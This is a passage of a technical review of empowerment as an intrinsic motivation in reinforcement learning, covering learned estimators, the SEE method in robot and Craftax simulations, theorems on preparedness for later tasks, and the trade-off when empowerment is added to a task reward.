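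Their definition of death also depends on the horizon. A patient under general anaesthetic has no empowerment over the next few minutes but will regain it when the drug wears off, so zero empowerment indicates death only if the horizon is long enough to include any recovery. But a living agent that is certain to die before a long horizon ends also has zero empowerment.

The evidence on survival is mixed too. Guckelsberger and Salge cite the shared-resource simulations to show that empowerment-maximising agents can survive serious shortages, but some agents in those simulations became indifferent to dying when the shortage was severe. In 2022, *The Problem of Meaning*, by Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, still described sensitivity to what matters in a given context as hard to engineer.

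Guckelsberger and Salge also consider whether an agent needs an explicit model of the world to behave this way. The agents in the block world had a perfect model, which no organism has. Guckelsberger and Salge cite Mohamed and Rezende, who in 2015 used only past experience to train a neural network to act as if it were maximising empowerment.

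## Learning to seek empowerment from experience

The agent that bridged a stream of lava had an exact model of its world and could test a thousand action sequences from each state it considered. In a larger world, an agent usually has to learn from experience what its actions do, and a thousand sequences would be a negligible share of the possible ones. For example, a game with 17 actions has about 10¹²³ possible 100-step sequences.

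The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which calculates empowerment exactly, has to go through every possible sequence of actions. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) calculate that with N actions, a horizon of K steps and S possible states, the computation it needs grows in proportion to Nᴷ × S². If the agent sees its world as images, S is also enormous, since a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹²⁰. The agent also has to repeat the calculation for every state it compares.

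Newer methods train neural networks on the agent's experience to estimate the empowerment of any state, including states that only resemble ones the agent has visited.

### Guessing the skill from the outcome

Most of these methods turn the calculation into a guessing game. The agent picks a skill at random, carries it out and records where it ends up. A classifier then uses the starting state and the outcome to estimate the probability that the agent used each skill. If it usually gives the right skill a high probability, the skills must lead to recognisably different outcomes. The same method works with action sequences in place of skills.

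To express this in bits, let Z be the skill, s the starting state and S′ the outcome. The mutual information between skill and outcome is

I(Z; S′ | s) = H(Z | s) − H(Z | S′, s)

The first term is easy to calculate, because the agent decides how often to use each skill. The second is the average of −log₂ p(z | s, s′), where p(z | s, s′) is the true probability that skill z produced outcome s′. The agent doesn't know this probability, so it substitutes the classifier's probability q:

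I(Z; S′ | s) ≥ H(Z | s) + average of log₂ q(z | s, s′)

The left side exceeds the right by the average of log₂ (p/q), which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. This divergence is never negative, so the right side never exceeds the left, and the two sides are equal when the classifier's probabilities match the true ones. David Barber and Felix Agakov published this variational lower bound in 2003.

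Suppose an agent uses four skills equally often, so H(Z | s) is 2 bits. If the classifier gives the right skill a probability of 0.8 every time, the average logarithm is −0.32, and the skills carry at least 1.68 bits. If it gives every skill a probability of one quarter, the bound is zero. If it is confidently wrong and gives the right skill a probability of only 0.01, the bound is still true but useless, at −4.64 bits.

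The agent can use the same quantity to improve its skills. After each attempt it receives a reward of log₂ q(z | s, s′) − log₂ p(z), where p(z) is how often it uses skill z. The reward is high when the outcome makes the skill easy to identify, so skills that end in the same places gradually come to end in different ones.

The estimate can be too low because the classifier is poor or because the agent has not learned the best skills for that state. Both problems vary from state to state, so they can distort the agent's comparisons between states. A state with high empowerment can get a low estimate just because the agent has rarely visited it.

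### Early learned agents

Mohamed and Rezende applied the bound to sequences of five actions and gave the agent only images as input. One network estimated which actions had led from the first image to the last, a second estimated how often to use each sequence, and a third estimated the empowerment of the starting state. The agent then followed the greedy rule.

The researchers first checked their estimates of empowerment in worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also calculate it exactly. Both the estimated and exact values peaked at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a world of two rooms. In the two-room world, the estimated and exact values had a correlation of 1.00.

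Mohamed and Rezende then added things that moved on their own or that the agent could move. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In a maze filling with lava, the agent walled itself into a corridor. It also learned to escape from a predator in a simple physics simulation. Being caught only moved the agent to a random place, but when a move is random, where the agent ends up doesn't depend on its actions.

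*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Soelch and colleagues, 2017) applied the same bound to continuous systems. In most of the experiments, the agent first learned a model of the dynamics from its sensor readings. It could then work out how a small change in its behaviour would affect its later empowerment, and adjust its policy to increase it. The trained policy was fast enough for real-time control because it did not have to calculate empowerment.

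The resulting agents swung up a pendulum, moved a ball to the middle of a box and kept a two-legged robot on its feet. A robot that has fallen over can still move its legs but can affect little else. The simulator's own reward for walking includes separate penalties for falling and for tilting the head, but this agent learned to balance without either penalty.

When Karl and colleagues put four balls in one box, each with its own policy, the balls kept away from the walls and closer to one another, but avoided colliding. They were drawn together because each ball's movements changed its 40 laser range readings more when another ball was near.

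Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, argue that variational bounds are often biased, train unstably and need too much data. They instead build on the linear-Gaussian channel from the section on physical systems. Neural networks map states and action sequences into new coordinates, in which the outcome is approximately a matrix times the actions plus noise. The matrix depends on the starting state, and water-filling over its singular values gives the empowerment. The method needs no classifier and can balance a pendulum from images. But the estimate is accurate only if the linear approximation is, and the networks must be trained on enough different action sequences from the states that matter.

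For *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues later rebuilt this method and the one from 2015, and trained each once on a pendulum and once on a ball in a box. The Gaussian-channel estimate correctly peaked with the pendulum upright and the ball in the middle, but the 2015 method missed both peaks. One training run per system is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the criticism by Zhao and colleagues.

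### Learning skills without seeking a better position

Another line of research used nearly the same mathematics to teach agents skills rather than to find good positions. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) gave an agent 30 skills, which they call options, on a noisy grid and rewarded it when a classifier could identify the skill from the agent's final position. With training, the skills came to end in different parts of the grid.

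Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") in 2018. It identifies the skill from all the states the agent visits, while several later methods identify it from the change from one state to another. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues write that these methods can learn varied behaviour in complex continuous worlds, whereas earlier empowerment-maximising methods struggled to scale beyond simple ones.

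Skill-discovery papers often mention empowerment, but their agents maximise only effective empowerment, the control that a set of policies exerts. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues point out that these methods generally assume a fixed starting state. Suppose every episode begins at the end of a corridor that leads to a large hall. A skill-discovery agent learns to reach as many distinct places as it can from there, but it gets no reward for being somewhere from which it could reach more. An empowerment-maximising agent would walk to the hall first, because it would have more skills to choose from there.

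Gregor and colleagues suggested that an agent could use their estimates of control to find states with many options, but their experiments trained only the options. They also noted that when such an agent reaches a new place, the classifier has not yet learned to recognise skills there, so the reward is low and the agent tends to leave. They argue that the agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control *after* learning, but it can't measure that control in advance.

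The experiments also show how important it is for a skill to be able to react to what happens. In one world, a safe corridor leads to a square patterned like a chessboard. On cells of one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other colour only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap it rarely escapes. Because moves sometimes fail, an agent that chooses its actions in advance soon loses track of which colour it is on.

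Open-loop empowerment is therefore low in the square and falls as the horizon gets longer, so an agent using it would wait in the corridor. An agent that observes its position as it moves can cross the square safely, and has the most options in the middle. In another comparison, on a noisy 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, fixed action sequences gave an agent the equivalent of about 5 distinguishable destinations, while reactive skills gave it about 46. The 2013 guess that reacting to observations would make little difference doesn't hold in worlds this noisy.

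### Two policies in one episode

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026) combines skill discovery with the search for a good position, using a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE). The information that an agent's skills carry is a lower bound on the empowerment of the state where they start, so a second policy can use this bound as a reward and look for states where it is high.

SEE trains both policies in the same episodes. For the first 100 steps, the position-seeking policy moves the agent to places where estimated empowerment is high. The agent then picks a random skill and follows it for up to 300 steps in the robot simulations, or up to 900 in a survival game. In this second stage, the agent practises its skills, and the results are used to measure how much control it has from the place it reached.

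The two policies depend on each other. The agent can't learn skills from every starting state, so the position-seeking policy determines where it practises. The agent's skills in turn determine which places look worth going to.

Each skill is a direction, represented by a vector z of length one. A neural network φ assigns every state a point in the same space as z, and the classifier scores a skill by how far the agent has moved in that direction:

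f(s, s₊, z) = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s)) / 0.1

Here s is a starting state and s₊ is a later state, a random number of steps ahead. In training, the classifier has to pick the skill the agent used from a batch that also includes other skills. With two-dimensional skills, a good solution would be for φ to resemble a map and for each skill to move the agent in a different direction on it.

Subtracting the logarithm of the average of eᶠ over random skills turns the score into an estimate of log q(z | s, s₊) − log p(z). The subtraction is necessary for a valid bound but discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues therefore leave it out for the first 30% of training, phase it in over the next 50% and apply it fully for the rest. They estimate a state's empowerment by averaging the expected reward of eight random skills that start there.

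Ji and colleagues prove that, for a given starting state, alternating between training a classifier perfectly and improving the skills ideally never reduces the information that the skills carry. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and the researchers acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply in practice.

### Where the agents went

Ji and colleagues tested SEE without task rewards in three robot simulations and in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. In each world, they chose which variables the classifier could see, and this determined which changes counted as outcomes.

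| World | What counts as an outcome | Position-seeking policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot in an arena with a ball | Everything: 42 variables, including joints and ball | Goes to the central region and stays | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer, the same robot and arena | The ball's position | Goes to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench, a gripper with three blocks | The blocks' positions | Moves behind the blocks and stays | Knock them in different directions |
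| Craftax-Classic | The agent's inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Craft, mine, build and fight |

The ant's preference for the middle matches the exact calculations in small grids. When only the ball counts toward the outcome, the ant has no control over the outcome unless it can reach the ball.

The two ant experiments don't fully separate these attractions, though. In the version where only the ball counted, the ball began at the centre of the arena, so an ant going to the ball was also going to the centre. In the other version, the ball lay 1.5 metres beyond the centre and its position was one of the 42 variables, so the ball may have been part of the reason the ant went that way. The gripper experiment separates the attractions more clearly. The gripper started at the edge of its play area, far from the blocks in the corner, and it went to the corner, where it could control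 the blocks, rather than to the middle.

For comparison, Ji and colleagues ran their own versions of the 2015 and 2020 methods in all three robot simulations. In Ant, the robot ended up almost where it started with both methods. In AntSoccer, it again mostly stayed still with the 2015 method. With the 2020 method, it sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where it could do little with it. In BuilderBench, the robot disturbed the blocks with both methods but didn't stay near them.

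The comparison isn't entirely even. Neither earlier method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues had to fill in the missing parts. Both methods also choose their whole action sequence in advance, and the sequences here were 30 steps long for the 2015 method and 100 for the other, far beyond the five steps Mohamed and Rezende had used. The results show that these methods don't scale easily, but a better implementation might improve their performance.

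### Tools, shelters and survival

Craftax-Classic is the hardest of the four worlds. The agent has 17 actions and sees only part of its surroundings. It has to eat and drink, and zombies and skeletons attack it. The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting stone or defeating an enemy. SEE's agents unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic-motivation method that Ji and colleagues found.

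In one episode, the position-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword in the first 100 steps. From there, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy, depending on which skill it used. Estimated empowerment and the number of achievements both rose during training.

The lead over earlier methods is less certain than it looks from the scores. Ji and colleagues give the training length as one billion steps in the main text but two billion in the list of settings. The training length also excludes side simulations, which added nearly one step for every step counted. The achievement count covers both stages of the episode, so it doesn't measure the position-seeking policy alone. Many of the achievements also involve collecting materials or making tools, which an agent would do if it wanted control over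 its inventory.

Early in training, the agents also surrounded themselves with crafting tables and plants at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues call these structures houses, see them as a defence, and compare them to the changes that the block-world agents of 2014 made to their surroundings. But those earlier agents built things because this raised their empowerment. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues list building houses among the skills, which the agent learns because they lead to distinguishable outcomes. Placing a table or a sapling uses items from the inventory, so some of the building may just be a way of changing the inventory.

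The main example of a house comes from one training run. Pictures from the other four runs show blocks the agents placed, but Ji and colleagues selected these episodes, and they don't report how often agents built something that would keep a zombie out.

The agents also learned to dodge and kill enemies. This fits the argument that death leaves an agent without empowerment, but other rewards could have the same effect, because an agent that collects a positive reward at every step has a reason to stay alive. The agent's other behaviour is more informative than its survival. When Ji and colleagues trained an agent with a reward for survival alone, it learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

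### High scores from small movements

An agent can have a high estimated empowerment without doing anything interesting. If a robot bends one joint slightly further for each skill, a sensitive enough classifier can tell all the skills apart. Adding noise solved a similar problem for the pendulum. In the robot simulations, Ji and colleagues add a little noise to the states while training the classifier, so that movements smaller than the noise don't help it distinguish skills. They also judge the agents by separate measures, such as the ant's distance from the centre.

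In one variant, the classifier learned only from the states where skills actually began, as the definition of empowerment requires. This worked with the ball and the blocks. But in Ant, where all 42 variables counted, the noise wasn't enough to stop the variant from scoring high information through tiny disturbances, and the position-seeking policy hardly moved.

For the robots, Ji and colleagues therefore normally used a looser classifier, which had more varied examples because it also took states from the middle of a skill as starting points. But by the middle of a skill, the agent's position already gives a clue to which skill it is following, so the classifier's score can include information that doesn't reflect control over the future. The robots' behaviour is good evidence that the method finds useful positions, but its estimate in bits isn't a strict lower bound on empowerment.

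In Crafter, the stricter classifier worked best. With the looser one, the empowerment estimates collapsed, even though the agents still unlocked many achievements. Training the stricter classifier involves copying the game when a skill begins and trying new skills from the same state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a physical robot.

Ji and colleagues also tested a more flexible classifier, replacing the difference φ(s₊) − φ(s) with a network that could combine the two states in any way. In Ant, the estimates of empowerment went up while the behaviour got worse. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 under the original method. The flexible classifier could identify skills from details that had little to do with where the ball went.

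Another test removed the link between the two stages by having the agent use the position-seeking policy in a quarter of its episodes and practise skills from the usual starting state in the rest. The agent learned good skills, but the position-seeking policy did not consistently reach the arena's centre or the blocks, because the agent has to practise its skills in a position to know whether that position is good.

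Leaving the subtraction out of the skill reward throughout training gave the highest achievement count, more than 9, but the resulting values no longer estimate a lower bound on empowerment. Applying the subtraction from the start led to far fewer achievements. Part of SEE's success in Crafter therefore comes from exploration early in training, before its estimates are valid, and the achievement count is an imperfect measure of how well an agent maximises empowerment.

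### Choosing what counts

Mohamed and Rezende hoped that if agents learned from images, designers would not have to choose which variables matter, because an agent could take account of everything it saw. Ji and colleagues choose the variables deliberately. In most of their environments, they give the classifier only part of the state and the policies all of it. An ant, for example, can use its joints to reach the ball but is not rewarded for moving them.

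The Crafter experiments excluded health, hunger and thirst from the outcomes. An agent with full control over its health could lower it as well as raise it, so empowerment over health would reward a skill for getting hurt. Restricting outcomes to the inventory avoids this, but it means the designers had already decided that having items was what mattered, leaving the agents to learn how to get and use them.

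Learned methods don't need help to ignore what the agent can't control. Gregor and colleagues showed an agent pairs of handwritten digits. Its actions could change either digit, but the environment picked a random handwritten example of each digit every time. There were 60,000² possible images but only 100 pairs of digits. The agent learned control equivalent to 99.5 distinguishable states, so it had learned to tell the digits apart and disregard the handwriting. If it could also have controlled the slant of each stroke, empowerment would have given it no reason to treat the slant as less important than the digit.

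## Whether many options now mean better results later

The definition of empowerment does not guarantee that an agent with many options will do well at a task it receives later. In 2013 Salge and colleagues made this expectation an explicit claim, the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment is a motivation that requires no task and produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. The reasoning is that an agent rarely knows which options it will need, so having many keeps it prepared and is a proxy for future success.

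Salge and colleagues named one clear exception, which is when the goal is a state with low empowerment. An agent that only maximises empowerment will not seek out such a state. For example, if somebody wants a parcel taken to the end of a dead-end corridor, the agent will stay at the junction, while an ordinary planning program with an explicit goal would easily deliver the parcel.

The exception matters less if the agent learns its task later. An agent waiting at the junction can go down the corridor once somebody asks it to, and it will probably get there sooner than it would from most other places. The hypothesis therefore covers two claims. The first is that an empowerment-maximising agent does useful things without ever receiving a task, and the second is that it will be in a good position when a task arrives. The pendulum experiments support only the first claim, because the upright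 position was both the most empowered state and the one engineers wanted.

Salge and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive. They asked in which situations maximising empowerment would help with a task specified later, and proposed trying it on more problems. Researchers gave more direct answers in 2025 and 2026.

### A guarantee for worlds with finitely many states

The strongest theoretical support is a theorem in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, the paper that also linked empowerment to central positions. Ji and colleagues consider an agent in state s₀ that has already learned a set of skills. It then receives a random task, which assigns a reward r(s) to every state s. The agent works out the expected return of each skill, meaning the average reward in the state where it stops, and follows the best one. Its average result over all tasks is

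J(s₀) = average over r of [max over z of Σ p(s | s₀, z) r(s)]

where the sum runs over all states, and p(s | s₀, z) is the probability that the agent stops in state s if it follows skill z from s₀. The theorem gives a minimum for this average:

J(s₀) ≥ I / (c√(2π))

Here I is the mutual information, measured in nats, between the skill and the state where the agent stops. One bit is 0.693 nats. The constant c is the maximum of ln(1 + x)/√x, about 0.8. The guaranteed return is therefore about half the information in nats. Since the theorem holds for any set of skills, the best guarantee comes from the set that achieves the state's potential empowerment.

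For one bit, the guarantee is 0.693 / (0.8 × 2.507), or about 0.35. Suppose an agent at a junction has two skills, one that reliably takes it to the left room and one for the right. If a task's reward is 1.5 in the left room and −0.7 in the right, the agent goes left and gets 1.5. If both rewards are negative, it goes to the room with the smaller loss. An agent that always went left would average zero over all tasks, because neither room is better in advance. Choosing after seeing the rewards raises the average to 0.80, well above the guaranteed 0.35.

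The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each with a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. In the main version, the variance is the same for every state, so no state is more likely than another to be valuable. The agent must already know what each skill would earn, so J leaves out any time spent finding out. J also leaves out anything the agent gives up to reach s₀. J resembles POWER, the average optimal value that Alexander Turner and colleagues calculate over many reward functions, but J allows the agent only the skills it already has.

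### How much the guarantee is worth

Ji and colleagues set the variance of each reward equal to the number of states, so the size of the rewards depends on how finely the designer divides up the world. To see why they do this, suppose the designer splits a state representing a room into two states, one for each half, and the agent spends equal time in each. With a fixed variance, the agent's return would average two independent rewards and vary less, although neither the room nor the agent's behaviour has changed. Doubling the variance when the number of states doubles cancels this effect.

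The table extends the junction example to more rooms. Each skill reliably leads to a different room, and the calculation ignores time spent at the junction.

| Rooms | Information (bits) | Guaranteed return | Actual average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.04 | 4.03 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.38 | 7.06 |

The actual return rises much faster than the guarantee. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test world, where the bound became looser as they added targets. This is mainly because the first step of their proof compares the best skill with just two alternatives, a single skill and the blend of all of them, whereas the agent can choose from the whole set. With 16 rooms, this step alone lowers the figure from 7.06 to about 1.55.

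The guarantee also looks small next to the rewards. In a world of 25 states, each reward has a standard deviation of 5, and even an agent with the highest possible empowerment is guaranteed a return of only 1.6, about a third of a standard deviation. In a world of 10,000 states, the highest possible guarantee is less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. An agent that could reliably reach any state would average about 2 standard deviations in the smaller world and nearly 4 in the larger one. The theorem therefore proves that information between skills and outcomes has some value, but it gives little indication of how much an agent in a large world will gain.

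The bound is also loose when control is weak. In another test, four actions each made one of four targets more likely, and Ji and colleagues varied by how much. The bound was closest to the actual return when the actions were most reliable. When an action makes its target only slightly more likely, halving that advantage halves the gain in return but cuts the information to about a quarter. Empowerment can therefore greatly underestimate the value of a state with unreliable options.

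### A more empowered state can be worse

Since the guarantee is only a minimum, a state with more empowerment can still give a lower return. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From the first, two skills each reliably reach a different target. From the second, three skills each reach their own target with a probability of 23/30, or about 77%, and otherwise end at one of the other two. They compare returns using a reward variance of 2 for the first state and 3 for the second, because they treat the two as separate worlds with different numbers of targets.

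This difference in scale affects the result. An agent choosing between two states in the same world would face the same reward scale in both, so the last row of the table shows the returns recalculated with a variance of 1 throughout. The last column adds a case with slightly more reliable skills.

| | Two targets, 100% reliable | Three targets, 77% reliable | Three targets, 84% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
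| Information (bits) | 1 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Average return, variance equal to number of targets | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| Average return, variance of 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On a common scale, the published example no longer shows a reversal, because the state with two targets is slightly better on both measures. But a small change to the numbers restores the reversal. If the three skills are 84% reliable, the agent does better with three targets, although an empowerment-maximising agent would still choose the state with two. This holds whenever their reliability is between about 78% and just under 90%.

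Errors reduce information more than they reduce returns. An agent with three perfectly reliable skills would have 1.58 bits of information. At 77% reliability, it loses 64% of that information but only 35% of its average return. Expected return is linear in the probabilities, so an agent with a 77% chance of reaching a valuable target gets 77% of the value, plus whatever the other targets bring. Information depends on how well the final state identifies the skill, and even occasional errors make the skill much harder to identify.

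Geometrically, empowerment is the radius of the set of reachable futures, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average return depends instead on the set's Gaussian width, which is how far the set extends in a random direction, averaged over many directions. One set can have a larger radius than another but a smaller Gaussian width.

### Many outcomes in a small space

In a continuous world, an agent can have unlimited empowerment and still gain almost nothing from its choice of skill. Ji and colleagues construct a state with K skills, each of which takes the agent to a different point and leaves it there. With probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, the agent stops before leaving its starting state, and its final state doesn't reveal which skill it chose. Otherwise, the final state fully identifies the skill. The final state therefore provides γ log K of information about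 the skill, which grows without limit as K increases.

All K points can lie within a tiny ball. If rewards change only gradually from place to place, every skill then earns nearly the same return. Suppose the reward can change by at most 1 per metre, γ is 0.95, and a million target points lie within a millimetre of a central point. The agent has about 19 bits of empowerment, but its best and worst skills differ in return by at most 0.0019. An agent that can walk to any of eight places spread across a ten-metre room has only 2.85 bits, but its choice could change its return by several units.

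This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the reward of each state is independent of the rewards of neighbouring states. Under that assumption, two neighbouring states can have completely different rewards. In most physical tasks, neighbouring states have similar rewards. For example, a cup that lands a millimetre from its intended place on a table has usually landed well enough.

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in learned estimates of empowerment. In a deterministic continuous world, a fixed set of skills reaches the maximum, γ log K, as soon as no two of their paths share a state after the start, even if the paths run close together. Garg and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount of noise to the agent's actions, for the same reason the pendulum calculations needed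 it.

Noise also keeps a million targets within a millimetre from counting as a million options, as long as it spreads outcomes over more than a millimetre. But the right amount of noise depends on the tasks. A millimetre matters to a watchmaking robot but not to one that delivers parcels, so whoever sets the noise is assuming which differences will matter later.

### Rewards that favour some outcomes

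The guarantee can also fail in a world with finitely many states, if tasks depend on some outcomes more than others. Suppose one door leads to a hall with a thousand rooms. The rooms all have the same value in any given task, although that value changes from task to task. Another door leads to two rooms whose values differ. An empowerment-maximising agent chooses the hall because it has almost 10 bits of empowerment there instead of 1, even though its choice of room will make no difference once the task arrives.

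Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of skills and any fixed total amount of variation in the rewards. Their construction puts all of that variation into differences that the agent's skills can't affect, so J is zero while the information stays at γ log K. They also point out that this could happen in their three-target example. If tasks mostly concerned those three targets, an agent that chose the other state for its higher empowerment would end up away from the targets it needed.

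A more general result describes how the guarantee shrinks as rewards become more uneven. Ji and colleagues multiply the original bound by √λ, where λ is the variance of the rewards in the direction in which they vary least. Reducing λ from 1, its value in the original theorem, to 0.01 lowers the guarantee for one bit from 0.35 to 0.035. If rewards never vary in one direction, the guarantee is zero. The agent may still do well, because its skills may affect the rewards that do vary, but its empowerment no longer guarantees this.

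A taxi driver who has no idea where the next passenger will be does well to wait at a central junction. If almost all the passengers are at the airport that night, it is better to wait there, even if only one road leads out. A driver who knows where passengers usually are can use that knowledge to decide where to wait, but empowerment depends only on what the agent can control.

Ji and colleagues call their theorem a partial answer to the 2013 hypothesis. Empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt in worlds with finitely many states and no favoured outcomes, but they conclude that the hypothesis does not hold in general for current definitions of empowerment and return.

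### Pre-training agents in grid worlds

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested whether training an agent to seek empowerment helps it learn a task later. Their agents moved around a grid with walls in episodes of 32 steps. During pre-training, the reward for each cell was its empowerment, which the researchers had calculated in advance from the rules of the grid. During fine-tuning, the same neural network learned to reach a goal cell.

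To avoid having to choose a single horizon, Schneider and colleagues introduced discounted empowerment, which adds up the empowerment values for many horizons:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

Eₙ(s) is the n-step empowerment of cell s, and the sum runs up to horizons of about 32 steps. The factor λ, unrelated to the λ in the previous bound, was 0.95 and gives longer horizons less weight. The 32-step values alone differ little between cells, as in the maze with a very long horizon, but the sum preserves the differences found at shorter horizons.

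The main comparison was between agents pre-trained to seek high-empowerment cells and agents with no pre-training. A second comparison used agents pre-trained to imitate the action frequencies that achieve the channel capacity in each cell, but not to look for better positions. With REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts a policy according to the returns of whole episodes, both pre-trained groups learned faster than the agents with no pre-training, and the agents pre-trained to seek high-empowerment cells learned fastest.

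Pre-training helped less when the horizon was very short or too long. Discounted empowerment did well without horizon tuning, and changing λ made little difference.

The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm.

| Algorithm | Input and goals | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with and without a baseline | Agent's position; separate training for each goal | Clearly faster learning |
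| Actor-critic | Agent's position; separate training for each goal | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | Images; random goals | No clear improvement |
| DQN | Images; random goals | Some improvement |

Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned REINFORCE and actor-critic agents on every possible goal, for a total of 835 runs per algorithm. For DQN, they describe faster learning and better final performance in one part of the paper but comparatively minor differences in another. They also tested REINFORCE in a grid where the agent slipped sideways 20% of the time. Agents pre-trained on five-step empowerment again learned faster than those starting from scratch.

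Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes learning less erratic, and that PPO and DQN benefit less because they already include ways to do this. That is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because the algorithm was not the only difference. The agents using PPO and DQN also saw images instead of positions and had to deal with changing goals.

The comparison with training from scratch has a similar weakness. With REINFORCE and actor-critic, pre-training took 16 million steps, as many as fine-tuning, and calculating empowerment required complete knowledge of how the grid works. An agent that will face many tasks can reuse the pre-training for all of them, but one that will face a single task might do better to use the extra steps to practise it. None of the comparisons included agents pre-trained on curiosity, visiting many cells or simply walking to the middle of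 the grid. The experiments therefore show that pre-training on empowerment can speed up later learning, but not that it does this better than other kinds of pre-training.

### Where theory and experiment overlap

The grid experiments satisfy the theorem's most important conditions. The grid has finitely many states, and no part of it is favoured, because either every cell is the goal in turn or the goal is a random cell. Under these conditions, theory and experiment both support the idea that empowerment prepares an agent for unknown tasks. However, neither result implies the other, because they concern different benefits. The theorem is about an agent that already has its skills and picks the best one, whereas Schneider and colleagues measured how quickly a single policy learns something new.

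The experiments did not test the conditions under which the theorem fails. An obvious follow-up would be to place most of the goals in one remote corner of the grid and test whether pre-training on empowerment still helps or starts to slow learning. Another would be to add a controllable object that no task involves, such as a switch with hundreds of settings, and count its setting as part of the outcome. The theory gives no reason to expect an agent that learned to stay by the switch to be well prepared for navigation.

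Evidence from continuous worlds is more limited. Garg and colleagues trained an empowerment estimator only on recorded movements. They report that using its estimates to guide the agent improved exploration in OGBench, a set of simulated goal-reaching tasks with sparse rewards. This supports a narrower claim than the 2013 hypothesis, because empowerment only guided where the agent searched and the task still set the goal. In the larger simulations of *Scaling Empowered Agents*, the agents received no task rewards, so their behaviour shows which positions they preferred but not how useful those positions would have been later.

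In both kinds of world, the designer's choice of outcomes largely determines whether empowerment is useful preparation for later tasks. The ant robot that learned to control only the ball is well prepared for tasks that involve moving it, but not for carrying something across the arena while leaving the ball alone. The theorem assumes that all outcomes are equally important. Restricting the outcomes can make this assumption more realistic, but only if the designer already knows something about the likely tasks.

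## Empowerment as a training reward

When designers add empowerment to the task reward, an agent may get more reward by keeping its options open than by doing the task. For example, an agent waiting at a junction for a task may stay there after the task arrives.

Designers add intrinsic rewards because some tasks give rewards too rarely for an agent to learn from them. Aubret and colleagues describe sparse-reward tasks, in which the agent receives no reward until it has completed a long sequence of specific actions. If a task requires ten particular actions in a row and there are five to choose from at each step, random attempts succeed about once in ten million. Until the first success, every attempt receives the same zero reward, so the agent can't tell which ones came close. Empowerment has a value in every state, so it can influence the agent's behaviour from the start.

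### When waiting pays better than working

Suppose the agent's reward at each step is r + βE, where r is the task reward, E is the empowerment of its current state in bits, and β is a weight chosen by the designer. The agent is at a junction where its empowerment is 3 bits. In a nearby dead end it would have no empowerment but would earn a task reward of 1 at every step. Staying at the junction earns 3β per step, so the agent moves to the dead end for good only if β is below one third. In general, the task reward in the dead end has to exceed β times the empowerment at the junction. If travel time is ignored, the discount factor γ doesn't affect the choice, because it scales both totals equally.

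The limit on β is much stricter when the task pays only once.

| Task | Empowerment reward given up | Agent does the task if |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dead end, earning 1 per step | 3β per step | β < 0.33 |
| Errand that pays 1 and costs four steps at 2 bits below the junction | About 8β | β < about 0.125 |
| Goal that pays 1 and ends the episode, γ = 0.99 | 300β | β < 0.0033 |

In the last case, an agent that reaches the goal gives up all the empowerment reward it could have collected afterwards. Many simulated tasks work this way.

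A designer also can't choose a safe β without knowing how much empowerment the environment offers. A control panel with a thousand settings provides almost 10 bits of empowerment per step, so the agent would leave it for the dead end only if β were below about 0.1.

A small β ensures that the agent will prefer the task once it has found some task reward, but not that it will find any. Until then, the agent can compare policies only by their empowerment, and reducing β doesn't change how they rank. The agent still heads for the junction and may wait there without ever trying the dead end.

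### Ways to keep the agent working

The simplest remedy is to lower β during training. Once it reaches zero, the task reward alone determines which behaviour is best. But Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, points out that such changes take effect late because the agent must first relearn its estimates of future reward. The designer also has to guess when the agent no longer needs the bonus. Pre-training on empowerment and then switching to the task, as in the grid-world experiments of the previous section, amounts to lowering β in a single step.

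Another remedy is to reward changes in empowerment instead of its level. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

β[γE(s′) − E(s)]

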